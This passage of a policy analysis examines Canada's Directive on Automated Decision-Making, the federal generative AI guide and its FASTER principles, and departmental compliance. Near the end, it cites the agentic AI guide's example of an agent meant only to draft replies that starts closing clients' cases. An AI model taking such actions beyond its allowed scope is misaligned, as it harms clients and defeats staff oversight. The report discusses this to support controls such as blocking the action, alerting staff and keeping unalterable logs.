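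This partly meets what respondents asked for in 2022. A senior official now has to vouch for each system, and the Secretariat gets a record of systems before they go into use. But departments still report on themselves, and the public may learn little about any particular system from an annual overview. A department that wrongly believes the Directive does not apply to its software will not send a summary.

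The Secretariat also lengthened the AIA, from 85 questions at the time of the consultation to 106 now. The proposed additions covered whether a department had tested the system with people with a range of disabilities, and whether any variable could be a proxy for a protected characteristic. A postal code, for example, can be a proxy for ethnicity in a city where ethnic groups live in separate neighbourhoods. The draft Directive added that departments should test systems for accuracy and possible human rights infringements.

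Another proposal would require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system, and to use these records to correct problems. The Secretariat presented it as a protection for people with disabilities, but it would help any client. It also partly addresses Brittany Smith's point to the parliamentary group that some harms appear only after a system launches. This duty and the new testing rules are less certain to have reached the final text than the longer questionnaire.

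The draft would have ended the exemption for Agents of Parliament, which covered seven offices, including those of the Auditor General, the Chief Electoral Officer and the Privacy Commissioner. The June 2025 scope guide from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat does not list them among its examples of excluded institutions, which suggests, but does not prove, that the exemption ended. People dealing with these offices deserve the same protection as anyone else. But the change raises a problem of independence, because a committee of ministers approves every level IV system, and these offices hold ministers to account.

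The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also proposed to drop the duty to release source code that the government owns. The 2023 text required departments to release such code unless it processed highly classified data or access-to-information law would protect it. The Secretariat argued for consistency, since the government had already rescinded the rule for its other software. That argument is weak, because code that helps to refuse someone a permit matters more to the public than most government code. The draft partly made up for the change. It kept the government's right to test vendors' software and would have peer reviewers examine the AIA and its supporting documents as well as the system. It also suggested that explanations of refusals could describe the weights of certain factors, which brings them closer to the French model.

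### Proposed bans and an outside submission

The fourth review also proposed that the government rule out some uses of AI. These included scoring people on their social behaviour, inferring ethnicity from physical features, and taking police action based only on a predicted probability of crime. Real-time facial recognition in public would be unacceptable, with limited exceptions. The Secretariat gave identifying people subject to a regulatory fine as an example of misuse.

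The Secretariat proposed putting the list of bans in an appendix to the Directive on Service and Digital, a broader set of rules for departments, rather than in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. There, the list could also cover uses that involve no administrative decision. It is unconfirmed whether the list became policy.

A list of banned uses would do more than the minimum controls that Deshaies had told the parliamentary group were probably worth attaching to some uses. A department could not offset a banned use with reassuring answers elsewhere in the AIA. But the general wording was too broad. According to one line, the government should not use AI that "could negatively impact individuals' human rights", which might describe almost any system that helps to decide on benefits or visas. The specific examples would be much easier to enforce.

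AIGS Canada, a non-profit that works on AI governance and safety, wanted stricter rules for advanced systems. In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it asked for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight, scenario planning and mandatory safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The organisation wanted safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation.

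Requiring a safety case would be excessive for most systems under the Directive. A tool that sorts dormant benefit claims needs good testing and a way to correct mistakes, but a safety case would add a lot of paperwork for little gain. The request is more reasonable at level IV. The Treasury Board already has to approve those systems, and a safety case would give ministers evidence beyond a score and the department's own answers. The November draft required no safety case at any level. If the Secretariat keeps to its two-year schedule, the next full review is due around the middle of 2027.

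## Federal guidance on generative AI

The Directive applies only to software used in administrative decisions. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images in response to a prompt, is often used for tasks that involve no such decision, such as shortening a memo or fixing a script. In those cases, the department does not have to complete an AIA or meet the requirements for an impact level.

These uses can still do harm. The employee might paste a client's medical details into a public website or put an invented statistic in a minister's briefing note. In *Guide on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a slide deck from her time as Chief Information Officer, Catherine Luelo (2023) wrote that departments were looking for advice on such problems.

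The Secretariat released its guide on 6 September 2023. In her message to departments, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Luelo called it "preliminary guidance". A second version followed on 20 February 2024, after academics, unions and industry had commented. It added sections on departments' responsibilities and on record-keeping, according to the timeline in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI)*. The tone also became a little warmer, as the section titled "Challenges and concerns" in the first version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the use of Generative AI* (2023), became "Challenges and opportunities".

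According to Macdonald's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service* (2025), another update to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* was under way in October 2025. The Secretariat last modified the page in August 2026, but it was still the second version. Its example of a model with outdated training data is ChatGPT-3.5, whose data ended in early 2022. That example is dated, but the basic advice still applies, because newer models can also make things up and a supplier can still keep a copy of a prompt.

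### The FASTER principles

The guide's six principles form the acronym FASTER. Each applies to employees who use a tool and to departments that deploy one, though departments have extra duties.

| Principle | What a public servant should do | What a department should add when it deploys a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Check content for bias and for compliance with human rights, accessibility and fairness obligations | Consult the people affected; test for bias before and after launch |
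| Accountable | Take responsibility for the content and make sure it is accurate and legal | Set up monitoring and oversight |
| Secure | Use a tool suited to the sensitivity of the information | Assess cyber risks; test public tools against deliberate attacks |
| Transparent | Label AI content and tell a manager about it | Tell users they are dealing with AI; publish information on the model and its training data |
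| Educated | Learn what the tool does well and badly, and how to prompt it | Give employees access to training |
| Relevant | Use AI only where it suits the task, and consider its environmental cost | Assess the environmental impact before buying or building |

The strictest rule falls under the security principle: public servants must not enter personal information into a public online tool, because the supplier might store a copy, which would make the entry an unlawful disclosure. They may enter it into a government-controlled system if the right privacy and security measures are in place.

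Other parts leave more to judgment, and some are hard to follow as written. One line tells employees not to use generative AI "when factual accuracy or data integrity is needed". Read literally, that rules out using it for briefing notes, which the Secretariat allows elsewhere in the guide if the employee checks them. The guide also says in one place that employees should tell a manager whenever they use the tools in their work, and in another that they should do so only for "substantive" use.

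The Secretariat gives examples of low-risk and higher-risk uses. Inviting colleagues to a team-building event is low-risk, and so is editing a draft that other people will review. Deploying a chatbot for the public or summarising a client's information is higher-risk. The Secretariat advises departments to experiment with low-risk uses first and adapt their precautions to each use. As in the AIA, risk depends on the use, but there is no questionnaire or score. The employee or the department judges the risk and does not have to publish that judgment.

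### An internal email and a benefit application

Suppose an employee asks a chatbot to draft an email moving a team meeting. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's scope guide lists drafting documents among the activities outside the Directive, because they do not affect anyone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The employee does not need an algorithmic impact assessment, but privacy, security and information management rules still apply. Under the generative AI guide, the employee should also check the draft and tell management that they used the chatbot to help write it. The department can usually treat the working material as a transitory record, which it need not keep for long. Anyone can still use access-to-information law to request the documents the department holds.

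Suppose a department gives an officer who decides benefit claims a chatbot that summarizes a 40-page application in one page. Under the scope guide, the Directive covers this use even though the officer makes the decision. If the summary leaves out a doctor's letter, the officer may refuse the claim without knowing that the letter exists. The Directive also covers a chatbot that assesses the application or recommends a refusal, because its output, like the summary, can change what the officer decides.

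The department must therefore complete an AIA and meet the duties that follow from it. Calling the tool a summariser does not by itself lower the impact level. The privacy rules also apply, because a summary or risk rating about an applicant can be new personal information that the department must protect.

The Secretariat doubts that generative AI suits this work at all. The model is opaque, which makes it hard to give a refused applicant proper reasons. Its output can also vary between similar prompts, so two people with nearly identical claims might get different summaries. A department could check for this by running the same application through the tool many times, though the summaries could all contain the same error.

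Suppliers may also forbid this use. According to the guide, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models for decisions about public assistance, and Google's prohibited automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being. These terms change, so a department's lawyers would need to check the current versions. A supplier's contract could be stricter than the Directive, which allows systems at level I or II to make decisions without human involvement.

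The two cases could involve the same software. An officer who uses an approved office chatbot for emails might paste in an application and ask for a summary. That use would support an administrative decision, but because the department had launched no new system, it would have no obvious occasion to complete an AIA. Whether anyone noticed would depend on the officer knowing which uses the Directive covers. The Directive is therefore easiest to apply when a department builds or buys a tool for a particular purpose, and general-purpose assistants make such tools less common.

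### Deshaies's role and the training course

Deshaies's team published the second version of the guide, but the guide lists no authors and its advice is the Secretariat's. Kaye reported that Deshaies gave presentations to agencies on AI technology and policy, but did not say whether they covered generative AI. By October 2025, Macdonald was Director, Responsible Data and AI, nearly the same title Deshaies had held, so there is no reason to credit Deshaies with the guidance that followed.

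Kaye also credits the Secretariat, not Deshaies personally, with the course that accompanies the guide, *Using Generative AI in the Government of Canada*. The Secretariat created it with the Canada School of Public Service, which trains federal employees. The course is taught live online in English and French, and a French session in May 2026 lasted two hours, according to the School's timetable. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, suggests the course as preparation for its own program for public servants, described in *AI Advantage*, because it covers the fundamentals of using generative AI.

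More than 3,000 people registered for the AI learning week that included the session, according to the Government of Canada's *Learning together*. Registration indicates interest, but not whether people did anything differently afterwards. A short introduction also suits the email case better than the benefit case, where an officer needs to recognise that an ordinary-looking summary carries legal duties.

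Some employees, by contrast, thought they could not use the tools at all. Dominic Rochon, Luelo's successor as Chief Information Officer, called this a persistent myth in a speech that the Canada School of Public Service published as *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Service* (2025). In a live poll just before he spoke, 32% of respondents said they had never used AI at work. Rochon said that controls alone could not manage AI and that employees would also need their own sense of right and wrong. His office had just released a short list of do's and don'ts, the Government of Canada's *Generative AI in your daily work*, which opens with a warning against putting protected, classified or personal information into public tools.

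### New rules and new pressure to adopt AI

In March 2025, the Government of Canada published its first AI strategy for the public service, the *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027*. It included plans for common risk management rules scaled to a system's impact, an ethics board to evaluate higher-risk projects at key stages, and new requirements on disclosing AI use. These measures could apply to generative tools that the Directive does not cover, since the strategy includes any AI that adapts after its initial training, whatever its purpose.

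The same strategy requires each department to identify three areas or services with problems that AI has a high potential to solve, and to consider AI when planning new initiatives. The pressure to adopt AI has since grown. Pringle (2026) reported in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* that the November 2026 budget set aside $1 billion for AI adoption while the government was on course to cut the public service by 10% by 2029. The Secretariat advises using generative AI to help employees, not to replace them, but offices that are losing staff will find this advice harder to follow.

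Progress on the oversight measures is less clear. By October 2026, the Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* (2026) offered guidance on disclosing AI use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a June briefing for the minister, cited the strategy and the AI Register as evidence of responsible adoption but did not mention an ethics board.

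The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) describes the AI Register as a milestone in carrying out the strategy. The register is more useful for purpose-built systems than for office assistants, because under the strategy it was to exclude AI embedded in other products. The strategy gives virtual assistants and spell checkers in commercial software as examples of what most registers exclude. A chatbot inside a word processor may therefore be missing from the register, even if everyone in an office uses it.

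In January 2026 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tried to settle who is in charge of AI in each department. Its *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) gives chief data officers a leading role in adoption and governance, although the functions it describes are only "recommended". It also advises departments to read both the Directive and the generative AI guide before they start. It changes neither of the two cases above, but an employee who is unsure about a use should now have someone to ask. The Secretariat also suggests that departments with little expertise experiment with free and low-cost online tools, which makes the ban on entering personal information into them even more important.

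The Government of Canada's newer *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* covers AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as producing content. For example, an agent might send an email and then update a file, whereas a chatbot would only draft the email for an employee to send. The guide adds two principles to FASTER. Bounded autonomy means that a department limits the data, tools and actions available to the agent. Recoverability means that staff can stop the agent and correct what it did, using logs that the agent cannot alter.

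In one of the guide's examples, an agent that should only draft replies to clients starts closing their cases during a busy period. The remedy is to block it from changing a case's status and to alert staff if it tries. This is a stronger protection than telling staff to be careful, because it still works when they are too busy to check. Departments must also consult on whether the Directive applies to any agent they are considering.

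### Compliance and the weakness of guidance

There is little public evidence on whether departments follow the generative AI guide. None of the audits that the Office of the Auditor General of Canada announced between January 2024 and November 2026 had departments' use of AI as its stated subject. The clearest example of compliance comes from the Secretariat, where the team that wrote the AI strategy disclosed that it had used Microsoft Copilot to group comments, summarise research and help draft reports. The team removed names first, had analysts review the results and labelled them as AI-assisted. It estimated that using Copilot saved about three weeks of work. This shows that a team can follow the guide and still benefit from the tools, but a team in charge of AI policy is not typical.

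Evidence from Ontario is less reassuring, though the province has its own rules and staff. According to CP24 (2026), the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that thousands of civil servants were using unsafe AI websites. If federal employees behave similarly, a written warning will not keep client data out of public tools unless departments also block the riskiest sites and provide a good alternative.

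One objection is that the Secretariat chose a weak instrument. Macdonald's slides describe the Directive as a "mandatory policy instrument" and the generative AI guide as "guidance". Most of the guide's advice uses "should", and where it uses "must", the obligation often comes from another law or policy. For example, an employee who puts a client's file into a public chatbot may break privacy law, but failing to label an AI-drafted memo is mostly a failure to follow advice. The National Union of Public and General Employees made a similar complaint about the government's national AI strategy, which is separate from its plan for the public service. In the union's *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026), its president, Bert Blundon, called for "effective and enforceable rules".

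The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat can set firmer requirements than those in its generative AI guidance. In May 2026 it told departments to make GCtranslate, a government translation tool, their default for routine internal translation. Its *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* requires each institution to confirm within 90 days that it has done so, and refers to the consequences of non-compliance. A professional translator must review high-impact translations, such as those for the public. The 90-day check covers only whether departments have adopted the tool, and no comparable check exists for the FASTER principles.

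Other rules can make the guide binding for a particular use. In design instructions published in February, the Government of Canada (2026) states that all AI help applications "must align" with the guide.

Guidance is probably enough for internal emails. Managers already answer for what their staff write, and a rule requiring a form for every draft would be impossible to enforce. The case for binding rules is much stronger for chatbots that serve the public. The Secretariat classes them as higher-risk, yet one that only directs people to government websites falls outside the Directive. AgPal Chat, for example, uses generative AI to help farmers find funding. If a tool like this failed to show a farmer a suitable program, the farmer might never apply, and there would be no decision to appeal. A short, mandatory and published assessment for public-facing generative tools would cover this gap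 without adding paperwork to everyday office use.
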